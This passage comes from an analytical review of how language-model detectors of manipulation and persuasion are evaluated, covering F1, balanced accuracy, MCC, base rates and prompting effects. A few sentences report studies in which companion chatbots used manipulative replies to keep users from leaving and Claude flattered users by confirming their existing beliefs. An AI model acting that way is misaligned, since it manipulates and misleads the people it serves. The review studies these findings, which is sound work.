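Wang and colleagues fine-tuned seven versions of Llama-2-13B on existing datasets and judged the one trained on Dreaddit, a collection of Reddit posts labelled for stress, to be the best. Its accuracy of 0.727 is slightly above the 0.724 of GPT-4 Turbo with a few-shot prompt, but the two models differ greatly in their mix of false positives and false negatives. The table gives the published counts for GPT-4 Turbo and counts rebuilt from precision, recall and accuracy for the fine-tuned models. It includes a third detector, Llama-2-13B fine-tuned on MentalManip's own training set.

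| | Innocent dialogues flagged | Manipulative dialogues missed | Accuracy | Positive-class F1 | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, trained on Dreaddit | 152 of 184 (83%) | 7 of 399 (2%) | 0.727 | 0.831 | 0.660 | 0.559 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, few-shot | 78 of 184 (42%) | 83 of 399 (21%) | 0.724 | 0.797 | 0.725 | 0.683 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on MentalManip | 69 of 184 (38%) | 66 of 399 (17%) | 0.768 | 0.831 | 0.768 | 0.731 |

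The Dreaddit model made 159 errors and GPT-4 Turbo made 161, so their accuracy is nearly identical. But the Dreaddit model flagged almost twice as many harmless dialogues as GPT-4 Turbo did. Their macro F1 scores differ by 12 points, and their weighted F1 scores by between 6 and 7.

Positive-class F1 does worse than accuracy here. The Dreaddit model scores 0.831, higher than GPT-4 Turbo and equal to the model trained on MentalManip, even though one of the two tied models flags 83% of innocent dialogues and the other flags 38%.

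Which existing dataset was best to train on also depends on the measure. The Dreaddit model scores lower on macro F1 than RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, when RoBERTa is fine-tuned on a dataset of malevolent dialogue responses. RoBERTa's macro F1 is 0.595, but its accuracy is only 0.651.

### Weighted F1 at other prevalences

On MentalManip, weighted F1 seems a reasonable compromise because it scores the rule that flags everything well below GPT-4. But this result depends on the share of dialogues that are manipulative, as shown by changing only that share while keeping GPT-4's zero-shot error rates fixed (31% of manipulative dialogues missed, 36% of innocent ones flagged).

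| Prevalence | Weighted F1, flags everything | Weighted F1, flags nothing | Weighted F1, GPT-4's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000 | 0.985 | 0.775 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 69% | 0.565 | 0.146 | 0.687 |
| 80% | 0.711 | 0.067 | 0.711 |
| 90% | 0.853 | 0.018 | 0.748 |

Flagging every text matches GPT-4's weighted F1 when about 80% of the test set is manipulative, and scores much higher than GPT-4 at 90%. A researcher who filtered the source material slightly more strictly than Wang and colleagues would have a test set on which weighted F1 almost completely hides over-flagging.

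At a prevalence of 1%, weighted F1 instead favors a detector that never flags anything, which scores 0.985. A detector that catches 90% of the manipulation and flags only 2% of innocent texts, a far lower false positive rate than any in the MentalManip table above, scores 0.984. Manipulation is presumably rare in a realistic stream of messages, so choosing by weighted F1 there would mean switching the detector off.

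Macro F1 can also be higher for a detector that flags nothing than for one that catches some manipulation. At 1% prevalence, flagging nothing scores 0.497, while a detector with GPT-4's error rates scores 0.410. This happens because each class's F1 depends on precision, and the precision of flags falls sharply when manipulation is rare. The much better detector, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, does score higher than both, at 0.727. Macro F1 gives both classes the same weight, but each class's score still depends on how common the other class is. Opitz shows that a common reason for choosing macro F1, that it "treats all classes equally", is therefore only loosely true.

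### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Two other measures are the usual suggestions for escaping these problems. Balanced accuracy, which Opitz calls macro recall, is the average of the share of manipulative texts that the detector flags and the share of innocent texts that it leaves alone:

- balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels when both are coded as 0 and 1:

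- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1, where every verdict is wrong, through 0 for guessing, to +1. The detectors in MentalManip's 583-dialogue test score as follows.

| | Recall | FPR | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.500 | undefined |
| Llama-2-13B, zero-shot | 99.7% | 96% | 0.520 | 0.154 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on Dreaddit | 98% | 83% | 0.578 | 0.291 |
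| GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | 68% | 40% | 0.642 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, few-shot | 79% | 42% | 0.684 | 0.365 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on MentalManip | 83% | 38% | 0.730 | 0.462 |

Balanced accuracy doesn't reward trivial detectors, because flagging everything, flagging nothing and tossing a coin all score 0.5 at any prevalence. Of the standard measures Opitz examined, only balanced accuracy has all five of his properties, including being unaffected by prevalence. It equals the accuracy the detector would have on a test set with equal numbers of both classes, so a reader can interpret it without knowing the actual proportions. GPT-4's error rates in Ma and colleagues' test give a balanced accuracy of 0.668 whether 69% or 1% of the texts are manipulative.

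Because balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence, it doesn't show that most of such a detector's flags would be wrong at 1% prevalence. It also doesn't show which error a detector makes more often. Few-shot GPT-4 Turbo's 0.684 could equally belong to a detector that misses nothing and flags 63% of innocent texts. Opitz discusses an alternative that partly addresses this, using the geometric mean of the two shares instead of the ordinary mean, which lowers the score when they are far apart. It gives GPT-4 Turbo 0.675 and the detector that misses nothing 0.607. Weighing the two error rates equally is also a judgement about how bad each error is, and a platform may have good reasons to reject it.

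Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that accuracy and F1 can dangerously overstate performance on imbalanced data, and that MCC is high only when a detector does well in all four cells of the outcome table. Zero-shot Llama-2-13B supports their view, with an F1 of 0.818 but an MCC of 0.154. MCC also stays the same if the two classes swap roles, as *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI models, points out, whereas F1 does not.

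The same review mentions that MCC may be undefined when two cells of the table are zero. This happens in the case that matters most here, when a detector flags everything. It then has no true negatives and no false negatives, so the formula becomes 0/0. Software often reports 0 instead, which is a sensible convention.

Opitz raises a more serious objection, arguing that MCC favours detectors with lopsided verdicts. In the MentalManip table, for example, MCC ranks the Dreaddit model (0.291) above zero-shot GPT-4 Turbo (0.269), although it flags 83% of innocent dialogues and GPT-4 Turbo flags 40%. Balanced accuracy ranks them the other way round. MCC rewards the Dreaddit model for the reliability of its rare "not manipulative" verdicts, 32 of 39 of which were right, compared with 111 of 238 for GPT-4 Turbo.

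This effect also occurs when the test set is balanced. On 500 manipulative and 500 innocent texts, a detector that misclassifies a quarter of each has an MCC of 0.5. A detector that catches all the manipulation but flags half of the innocent texts also makes 250 errors, all false positives, and its MCC is 0.577. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.75. I think this is a strong reason not to use MCC as the only score for screening people's messages, though a detector whose 250 errors were all false negatives would also score 0.577.

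MCC also changes with prevalence. GPT-4's error rates in Ma and colleagues' test give an MCC of 0.315 when 69% of texts are manipulative and 0.070 when 1% are. The lower value correctly reflects that most flags would be wrong at 1% prevalence, but this sensitivity means one can't compare MCCs from test sets with different proportions of manipulative text.

Opitz doesn't name a best metric, and he suggests reporting more than one number. When there are few classes, he recommends giving the recall of each. For a manipulation detector, that means reporting recall and the false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is calculated from these two figures, so it adds no information to them.

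### Persuaficial and subtle persuasion

F1 can also mislead when researchers use it to measure how well a detector works on harder texts. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Persuaficial, a benchmark of about 65,000 persuasive texts written by language models in six languages. Four models generated the texts from human-written persuasive originals in four ways: paraphrasing the original, rewriting it to make the persuasion subtler, rewriting it to make the persuasion stronger, and writing freely from a one-sentence neutral summary. The same four models then served as zero-shot detectors.

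The benchmark's definition of persuasion covers any specific use of language to influence readers, including open calls to action and justifications, so a flagged text in this study isn't necessarily manipulative. Accuracy and F1 are calculated the same way as in screening for harmful persuasion.

On the English data, paraphrasing hardly changed the detectors' F1. Free writing raised it by 9.75% on average and stronger persuasion by 5.33%, while subtle rewriting lowered it by 20.42%. These are relative changes, so a fall from 0.74 to 0.40 counts as 46%. The same pattern held in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

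Modzelewski and colleagues report F1 for these tests without precision or recall, but in the English tests the entire fall in F1 came from missed detections. Each test set combined 500 persuasive texts, which changed from one condition to the next, with the same 500 non-persuasive human texts. The team ran each detector on the non-persuasive texts once and reused the verdicts, so the number of false positives could not change.

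One can also estimate the number of false positives from F1. With 500 texts in each class, a detector that catches all the persuasive ones has an F1 of 1000 / (1000 + FP). In the free-writing condition on texts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, GPT-4.1 Mini had an F1 of 0.7148 on the output of each of the four generating models. Four identical scores are hard to explain unless the detector caught all 500 persuasive texts each time. That implies 399 false positives among the 500 non-persuasive texts. The same reasoning gives estimates for the other detectors and for the other two English sources, news articles from a SemEval competition and posts by diplomats from a dataset called DIPROMATS. If a detector missed a few of the freely written texts, its actual false positive rate is slightly lower than the estimate.

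| Detector | News: FPR, fall in F1 | Diplomats' posts: FPR, fall in F1 | ChangeMyView: FPR, fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23%, 46% | 31%, 34% | 80%, 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29%, 39% | 41%, 24% | 93%, 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34%, 15% | 50%, 15% | 92%, 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46%, 14% | 60%, 11% | 95%, 6% |

(The fall is the change in F1 from human-written texts to subtle rewrites.)

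The detectors that flag the most non-persuasive text tend to have the smallest falls in F1. Gemini 2.0 Flash looks robust to subtle persuasion partly because it flags so much text of every kind. A rule that flags every text would have an F1 of 0.667 in all conditions, with no fall at all. GPT-4.1 Mini's large fall on the news articles is real, since its recall dropped from about 72% to about 31%, but it started as the best of the four at telling persuasive text from non-persuasive text.

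On the human-written ChangeMyView texts, the four detectors had F1 scores of 0.623, 0.652, 0.664 and 0.667, so none did noticeably better than the 0.667 baseline from flagging everything. By the rebuilt counts, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged about 407 of the 500 persuasive texts and 399 of the 500 non-persuasive ones, and Llama 3.3 flagged about 466 and 464. Balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.52 for all four detectors, close to the 0.50 expected by chance. The drop in F1 understates how badly GPT-4.1 Mini does at telling the two classes apart on ChangeMyView. Its F1 is 0.740 on the news articles and 0.623 on ChangeMyView, while its balanced accuracy falls from about 0.75 to about 0.51.

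The labels may account for some of the false positives. The persuaders on ChangeMyView are all trying to change someone's mind, so many of the texts labelled non-persuasive could be failed attempts at persuasion. A detector that follows the benchmark's own definition would be right to flag those. The prompt itself discouraged flagging by telling the models to be very conservative and to answer "No" when not fully sure.

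On the subtle rewrites, all twelve combinations of detector and English source have an average F1 below 0.667, so flagging every text would score higher than using any of these detectors. But Gemini 2.0 Flash still flagged about 71% of the subtly persuasive news texts and 46% of the non-persuasive ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent, though not well enough to be useful. Some of the misses may not be errors, since a text rewritten to hide its persuasion may have lost some of it. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the generated English texts and found that 97.7% met the criteria for persuasiveness and for following the instructions, but that figure combines all four ways of writing, and most of the exceptions are probably subtle rewrites.

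## How the rarity of harmful persuasion changes what a flag means

Manipulative dialogues make up 69% of MentalManip's consensus version, and persuasive texts make up half of each English Persuaficial test set. Such texts are presumably far rarer in an ordinary stream of messages, so a detector's flags are much more likely to be wrong there, even if it is just as accurate on each kind of text as it was in the test.

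### From error rates to precision

Suppose a detector screens N texts, a share p of which are manipulative. It flags N × p × recall manipulative texts and N × (1 − p) × FPR innocent ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

- precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR)

Bayes' rule converts the probability that a detector flags a manipulative text (recall) into the probability that a flagged text is manipulative (precision).

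In Ma and colleagues' test, GPT-4 had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 36%. If it screened 10,000 conversations at those rates, and 100 of them were manipulative, it would flag 69 of the manipulative conversations and about 3,520 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Its precision would be 1.9% (69 of 3,589 flags), compared with 81% on the test set.

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

- odds of manipulation after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall / FPR)

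For GPT-4, the ratio of recall to false positive rate is 1.94, so a flag roughly doubles the odds that a text is manipulative, whatever the prevalence. In the test set those odds were already 2.24 to 1, so doubling them gives high precision. At 1% prevalence they start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them only to about 1 to 51.

| Prevalence | Precision at GPT-4's error rates | False flags per correct flag | FPR at which half of all flags would be right |
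|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (test set) | 81% | 0.2 | any |
| 50% | 66% | 0.5 | 69% |
| 10% | 18% | 4.6 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 51 | 0.70% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 514 | 0.07% |

The last column is recall × p / (1 − p). Recall can't exceed 1, so when manipulation is rare, the FPR must be no higher than about the prevalence for half of the flags to be right. Better recall raises precision only slightly. If GPT-4 caught all 100 manipulative conversations and still flagged 36% of the innocent ones, its precision would rise from 1.9% to 2.8%. Cutting the FPR to a tenth instead would raise precision to 16%.

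An FPR that low is also hard to demonstrate. Even if a detector flagged none of the 270 innocent dialogues in Ma and colleagues' test, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for its FPR would be 1.4%, twice the 0.70% in the table. A test would need about 550 innocent texts with no false flags to lower that limit to 0.70%, and about 5,500 to lower it to 0.07%.

### Testing the formula on toxic comments

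The calculation assumes that recall and the FPR stay the same when the mix of texts changes. The results in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) allow a clean test of this assumption, though for toxic comments rather than manipulation. Ghorbanpour and Fraser had three small open models classify the sentences in JigsawToxic, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia comments in which 10.8% of the sentences are toxic. They also scored the models on balanced versions, made by randomly discarding non-toxic sentences.

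Llama-3-8B found 98% of the toxic sentences in both the balanced data and the full dataset, but its precision was 76% on the balanced data and 28% on the full dataset. The balanced scores imply a false positive rate of about 30%. With that rate and a prevalence of 10.8%, the formula gives a precision of 28.1%, close to the measured 28.35%. Nearly all of the drop in precision therefore came from the lower share of toxic sentences in the full dataset.

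Mistral-7B's precision fell from 77% to 29% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 88% to 47%, while both models still found more than 90% of the toxic sentences. The prompt included an instruction to answer "no" if unsure, yet Llama-3 and Mistral flagged 37% of all sentences. Precision was below 30% only for Llama-3 and Mistral on JigsawToxic, though Ghorbanpour and Fraser describe it as "often below 30%". It ranged from 43% to 59% on their datasets of hate speech, where more than a third of the sentences are harmful, and offensive language, where about a third are.

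In their main experiments, they mixed harmful and harmless sentences in one long numbered list and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The share of sentences Llama-3 flagged was then closer to the true share than when it judged each sentence alone, although it still often picked the wrong ones. They suggest that the list helps the model estimate how many sentences are harmful. A detector that sees one message at a time doesn't have this information.

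### GPT-4 on a whole film corpus

MentalManip includes a natural experiment on the same effect, because Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo both to search for manipulation and to classify the finished test set. With a zero-shot prompt in both cases, 34% of the 1,378 flags the researchers checked from the unfiltered film corpus were correct, compared with 79% of the model's flags on the enriched test set.

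Bayes' rule predicts the direction of the drop, but its size is also informative. On the test set, GPT-4 Turbo had a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 40%, so a flag multiplied the odds of manipulation by 1.7. At those error rates, precision would be 34% only if about 23% of the dialogues in the film corpus were manipulative. That seems too high, even for film drama, and Wang and colleagues call manipulative language relatively sparse in conversation.

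If manipulation was rarer than that, the model must have flagged ordinary film dialogue less often than it flagged the innocent dialogues in the test. The table shows the false positive rate that would produce a precision of 34%, assuming recall was still 68%.

| Assumed prevalence in the film corpus | Implied FPR on the film corpus |
|---|---|
| 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
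| 1% | 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues don't report how many dialogues GPT-4 Turbo flagged in total. That number would be enough to estimate how often it flagged innocent dialogues, since about two thirds of the flags were false and innocent dialogues presumably made up most of the corpus. Wang and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the 1,378 dialogues to check, and they labelled these themselves instead of giving each one to three students, so the 34% and the 79% may reflect slightly different labelling standards.

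### Hard and ordinary innocent text

The film corpus supports the main objection to the 1.9% figure, that a detector has no single false positive rate. The rate is an average over many kinds of innocent text, and it changes when the mix changes. JigsawToxic fitted the formula so well because Ghorbanpour and Fraser removed non-toxic sentences at random, which did not change the mix. Filters meant to find manipulation had selected all of MentalManip's innocent dialogues, so the 36% probably overstates how often GPT-4 would flag ordinary conversation.

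Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured this difference directly in an audit of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that platforms use to screen messages. A software company commissioned the audit, which covered six of the 15 harms the service can detect, including romance scams and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money, codes or access). Tuzhykov used language models to write 2,332 test messages and conversations, about half of them harmless, and sorted the harmless ones by how closely they resembled harm.

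| Kind of harmless text | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful case with the harmful elements edited out | 10 of 171 | 5.8% |
| Legitimate message on the same topic | 8 of 624 | 1.3% |
| Warning or educational text | 0 of 133 | 0% |
| Account of an incident that is over | 0 of 126 | 0% |
| Unrelated everyday message | 0 of 99 | 0% |

The FPR depends on the kind of text, and a test made up only of edited harmful cases would have given an FPR nearly four times the overall 1.6%. Everyday messages make up most real traffic but are the smallest group in the table, with 99 texts. None of them was falsely flagged, but the true FPR for everyday messages could still be as high as 3.7%, which at 1% prevalence would make about four in five flags wrong.

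Tuzhykov calculated such worst cases for each harm by combining the lower end of the interval for recall with the upper end of the interval for the FPR. For social engineering in English, the service had a precision of 96% on the balanced test set, but its worst-case precision was 50% at 10% prevalence and 8% at 1%. With the measured recall of 92.5% and FPR of 4.3%, precision at 1% prevalence would be 18%, so most flags would be wrong even though the service is a far better detector than GPT-4 was on MentalManip.

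Synthetic messages may also be easier to classify than real ones. The service's recall was 68% on 54 cases written by a model family that had supplied none of the other cases, and it flagged 2 of the 26 harmless texts among them. Both figures are worse than on the rest of the set, though the sample is tiny. Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure false positives on their own traffic.

Even if the objection is right, GPT-4's precision could still be low. If only 2% of the innocent conversations among the 10,000 resembled manipulation as closely as MentalManip's do, the model would flag about 70 of those 198 at an FPR of 36%. That is about as many as its 69 correct flags, so precision couldn't exceed 50% even if the model never flagged any of the other 9,702 innocent conversations. If 5% were that hard and the model flagged 1% of the rest, precision would be about 20%.

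The 1.9% therefore illustrates the arithmetic, and the true precision in ordinary conversation is probably higher. It would still be far below the 81% on the test set unless innocent conversations that resemble manipulation are very rare. Recall could also differ in real traffic, because real manipulators have a reason to be subtle, and Tuteliq Detect caught 88% of subtle cases compared with 94% of overt ones.

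### Hate speech on an ordinary day of Twitter

Hate speech research has gone further than manipulation research because it includes tests on random samples of real posts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, with three annotators for each tweet. Across eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets in the random samples were hateful.

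No threshold gave any of the detectors both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a much newer model than those tested on MentalManip, achieved high recall only with very low precision. Its prompt included a long definition of hate speech and an instruction to classify merely offensive posts and general profanity as "non-hate".

Of the 0.5% of tweets that the best conventional detectors scored as most hateful, 38% were offensive but attacked no protected group. These were the largest source of false positives. Most of the other false positives quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, or had a meaning that depended on context or spelling.

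In *HateDay*, an earlier dataset from the same project, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in real traffic in every language, from 2.5 times as many in French to 19 times as many in Portuguese. These offensive tweets are innocent but hard to tell from hate speech. A Portuguese detector that wrongly flagged one in 19 of them would produce as many false flags as there are hateful tweets.

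HateDay also compares detectors' average precision on different kinds of test. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. It was 87% on short test cases written to probe known weaknesses, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9% on the representative tweets. Some of that decline comes from the lower prevalence of hateful text, because a detector that ranks texts at random has an average precision about equal to the prevalence. Only 0.7% of the representative tweets were hateful under HateDay's definition, so 9% is far better than chance, but it is still much too low for removing posts automatically.

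The detectors were more useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At a prevalence of 0.29%, roughly 1 in 22 of those top-scoring tweets was hateful, compared with 1 in 345 overall. This precision of about 4.5% may be acceptable if a person reads each flagged tweet before anything happens to it, depending on how much harm the errors do and how much time the reading takes.

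These results concern hate speech and apply to manipulation only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close. Quarrels and pleas for help share much of their wording with manipulation, as offensive tweets do with hate speech, and they are surely more common than manipulation. Manipulation may well be harder to detect, because it has no equivalent of a slur.

### How common manipulation is in real traffic

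The calculation also lacks a figure for prevalence. Published figures range from well under 0.1% to more than half, mostly because they measure different things in different places.

Some of the high figures come from situations in which manipulation was likely. In their public policy experiment, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's responses when they explicitly steered it towards manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) looked at how chatbots reply when a user says goodbye, a moment when the app benefits from keeping the user. Researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and the share that were manipulative ranged from 0% to 59% across the apps. Neither study shows how often manipulation occurs in conversation generally.

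*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real chatbot use, covering 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form, a serious potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In these cases, the chatbot usually flattered users by confirming what they already believed, which overlaps with manipulation but isn't the same.

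Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. If manipulation occurred at the same rates, a detector with GPT-4's error rates would be right about 14% of the time when it flagged a conversation on relationships and lifestyle, and less than 2% of the time when it flagged one on software development.

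Sharma and colleagues' rates come from language models, and a rate measured by a detector includes that detector's errors:

- share of texts flagged = p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR

With its error rates on MentalManip, GPT-4 would flag 35.6% of a stream with no manipulation and 35.9% of a stream in which 1% of the texts were manipulative, so a platform could learn almost nothing about prevalence from its flag count. The classifiers in the Claude study were surely much better, and they worked in two stages, with one model screening out irrelevant conversations before another rated the rest. But an FPR of one in 1,300 would produce the whole 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the ratings were within one severity level of a human's rating, which can't rule out errors that rare.

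The same caution applies to the flag count in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and colleagues, 2026), which is not a verified prevalence. The researchers recorded about 2 million chat messages from the children's gaming platform Roblox, after its own filter had acted on them, and grouped them into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines. A language model flagged 7,254 blocks (18.7%) as unsafe, a category that includes grooming but also bullying, sexual content and the sharing of personal details.

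Prevalence also depends on the size of the blocks. If one in 250 messages were unsafe and the unsafe messages were scattered at random, 18% of 50-message blocks would contain at least one. False flags accumulate in the same way. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages would raise at least one false alarm in about 39% of innocent 50-message conversations, if its errors were independent. So a platform needs to measure prevalence and the false positive rate on the same unit, either messages or whole conversations.

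*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) studies grooming detectors that check a chat turn by turn and stop at the first risky turn. The dataset has 11,802 normal chats and 69 grooming chats. A detector that raised a false alarm in only 1% of the normal chats would produce 118 false alarms, so even if it caught every groomer, only about 37% of the chats it flagged would be grooming. The paper attributes an increase in false positives to this imbalance. The imbalance gives the detector many more normal chats to flag by mistake, but it doesn't make the detector more likely to flag any given one.

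The closest thing to a human-labelled estimate of how common harmful persuasion is in ordinary traffic is a by-product of the 2026 Twitter study. Annotators marked scams, which Tonneau and colleagues define as attempts to deceive users for financial or personal gain, in a random sample of 80,000 tweets. By majority vote, 148 tweets were scams (0.19%), but at least one annotator marked 955 (1.2%) and all three agreed on only 34 (0.04%), so the estimate varies 28-fold depending on how the labels are combined. Scams are only one kind of harmful persuasion, and public tweets probably contain less guilt-tripping and emotional pressure than private messages between people who know each other.

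A random sample of the traffic that a detector will screen would let researchers estimate both the prevalence of manipulation and the detector's error rates. Annotators would have to label every conversation without seeing the detector's output. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 conversations would contain about 100 manipulative ones. If the detector flagged 69 of those 100, the 95% interval for its recall would run from 59% to 77%. The estimate of its false positive rate would be much more precise because it would use about 9,900 non-manipulative conversations.

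Measuring precision alone takes much less labeling, because it requires labels only for a random sample of the flagged conversations. If 10 of 500 flags were correct, the confidence interval would be 1.1% to 3.6%, narrow enough to tell a precision of 2% from one of 20%. Estimating how much manipulation was missed takes far more labeling. In the example of 10,000 conversations, about 1 in 200 of those GPT-4 left unflagged is manipulative, so a sample of 500 would contain only two or three manipulative ones.

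## How chain-of-thought prompting shifts missed and spurious detections

In the two 2024 studies that tried chain-of-thought prompting on MentalManip, it mostly led models to flag more dialogues, both manipulative and innocent, rather than reducing both missed manipulation and false accusations as people who try it hope. Results from newer studies of related tasks conflict with that finding and with one another.

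### Four prompts for GPT-4

Ma and colleagues tested one preview version of GPT-4 on the same dialogues with four different prompts, and they report the number of misses and false positives for each. Dividing the misses by the 605 manipulative dialogues in the rebuilt test set, and the false positives by the 270 innocent ones, gives the rates.

| Prompt | Manipulative dialogues missed | Innocent dialogues flagged | Accuracy |
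|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 187 (30.9%) | 96 (35.6%) | 0.677 |
| Few-shot | 180 (29.8%) | 94 (34.8%) | 0.687 |
| Chain-of-thought | 159 (26.3%) | 101 (37.4%) | 0.703 |
| Intent-aware | 130 (21.5%) | 110 (40.7%) | 0.726 |

Adding three labelled examples changed very little. Compared with the zero-shot prompt, the chain-of-thought prompt led to 28 fewer misses and 5 more false positives, and the intent-aware prompt led to 57 fewer misses and 14 more false positives.

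Ma and colleagues developed intent-aware prompting, in which GPT-4 reads the whole dialogue and summarises each speaker's intent separately, in one sentence. The dialogue and both summaries then go into a further prompt for a verdict. In one of their examples, a father turns up unannounced and asks his furious daughter to call him Dad, and GPT-4 summarises his intent as wanting to re-establish their relationship. The method draws on research into theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people think and want. People who are weak at this are easier to manipulate.

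The chain-of-thought row probably doesn't test written reasoning. Its prompt contains the instruction "Just answer with 'Yes' or 'No', and don't add anything else", followed by "Let's think step by step". If GPT-4 obeyed the first instruction, it wrote only one word, and the 28 recovered misses only show how much one extra sentence in the prompt can change the verdicts. The intent-aware method is a better test of written reasoning because it makes the model write something relevant before it decides.

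Precision was almost the same with the zero-shot prompt (0.813) and the intent-aware one (0.812), because correct flags increased along with mistaken ones. Someone who read only the precision and recall columns would think that the new method finds more manipulation without wrongly flagging more innocent speakers.

### Better discrimination and greater readiness to flag

A detector can miss less manipulation simply by flagging more text, without getting better at recognising manipulation. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates improvements in recognition from changes in how readily a detector flags text.

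Suppose the detector gives each dialogue an internal score for how manipulative it seems. The scores of innocent dialogues form a bell curve, and those of manipulative dialogues form another of the same width, centred on a higher score. The detector flags every dialogue that scores above some cutoff. Two numbers then describe its behaviour:

- d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At 0 the curves coincide and the verdicts carry no information.
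- The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is 0 at the midpoint and negative below it, where the detector flags more readily.

Both come from recall and the false positive rate. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

- d′ = z(recall) − z(FPR)
- c = −½ × (z(recall) + z(FPR))

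With the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.691 (z = 0.50) and a false positive rate of 0.356 (z = −0.37), so d′ is 0.87 and c is −0.06.

| Prompt | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.1% | 35.6% | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Few-shot | 70.2% | 34.8% | 0.92 | −0.07 |
| Chain-of-thought | 73.7% | 37.4% | 0.96 | −0.16 |
| Intent-aware | 78.5% | 40.7% | 1.02 | −0.28 |

A d′ of 0.87 means that a random manipulative dialogue would score higher than a random innocent one 73% of the time. A d′ of 1.02 raises this modestly, to 77%.

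Most of the drop in misses came from the change in criterion, which made GPT-4 readier to flag dialogues. If d′ had risen to 1.02 while c stayed at −0.06, GPT-4 would have missed about 171 manipulative dialogues and flagged about 88 innocent ones. By this estimate, better discrimination prevented about 16 of the 57 misses that were eliminated, and the change in criterion prevented the other 41. The change in criterion also explains the whole increase in false positives, since better discrimination alone would have reduced them.

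A flag from GPT-4 multiplies the odds of manipulation by about 1.9 with either prompt, so a flag from the intent-aware prompt is no stronger as evidence than one from the zero-shot prompt. When GPT-4 does not flag a dialogue, the odds are multiplied by 0.36 with the intent-aware prompt and 0.48 with the zero-shot prompt, so the absence of a flag is more reassuring with the intent-aware prompt.

These calculations rely on the two bell curves having the same width, which can't be checked from a single pair of rates per prompt. Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids this assumption but requires the model's scores.

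### Which changes are larger than chance

Intent-aware prompting clearly reduced misses. They fell from 187 to 130, a drop of 3.7 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent samples. A paired test supports the same conclusion, because the two prompts' misses total 317, so McNemar's statistic is at least 57²/317 = 10.2.

The result for the chain-of-thought prompt is less certain. The prompt led to 28 fewer misses, a difference of 1.8 standard errors on the unpaired test, which is just short of significance. The difference would be significant on a paired test if the two prompts disagreed on no more than 204 of the 605 manipulative dialogues. That seems likely, because the prompts differ by one sentence.

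The increase in false positives from 96 to 110 is 1.2 standard errors on an unpaired test, which is within sampling error. The 95% interval for the change in the false positive rate runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 13. On a paired test, the increase would be significant only if the two prompts led to different classifications for at most 50 of the 270 innocent dialogues, and Ma and colleagues don't report that number.

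The same unpaired comparison shows a clear change in the criterion (3.2 standard errors) but not in d′ (1.2). The intent-aware prompt made GPT-4 more likely to flag manipulation, but may not have made it better at telling manipulation from innocent talk.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off but call the reduction in misses "far more critical" and the real-world impact of the added false positives minimal. They have mental health support in mind, where early detection allows someone to step in. That may be a good reason to accept more false positives among people who seek help with a manipulative relationship. But the ratio of 57 fewer misses to 14 more false positives depends on the test set, in which 69% of dialogues are manipulative. If only 1% were manipulative, the same change in rates would produce about 54 more false positives for each additional manipulative dialogue detected.

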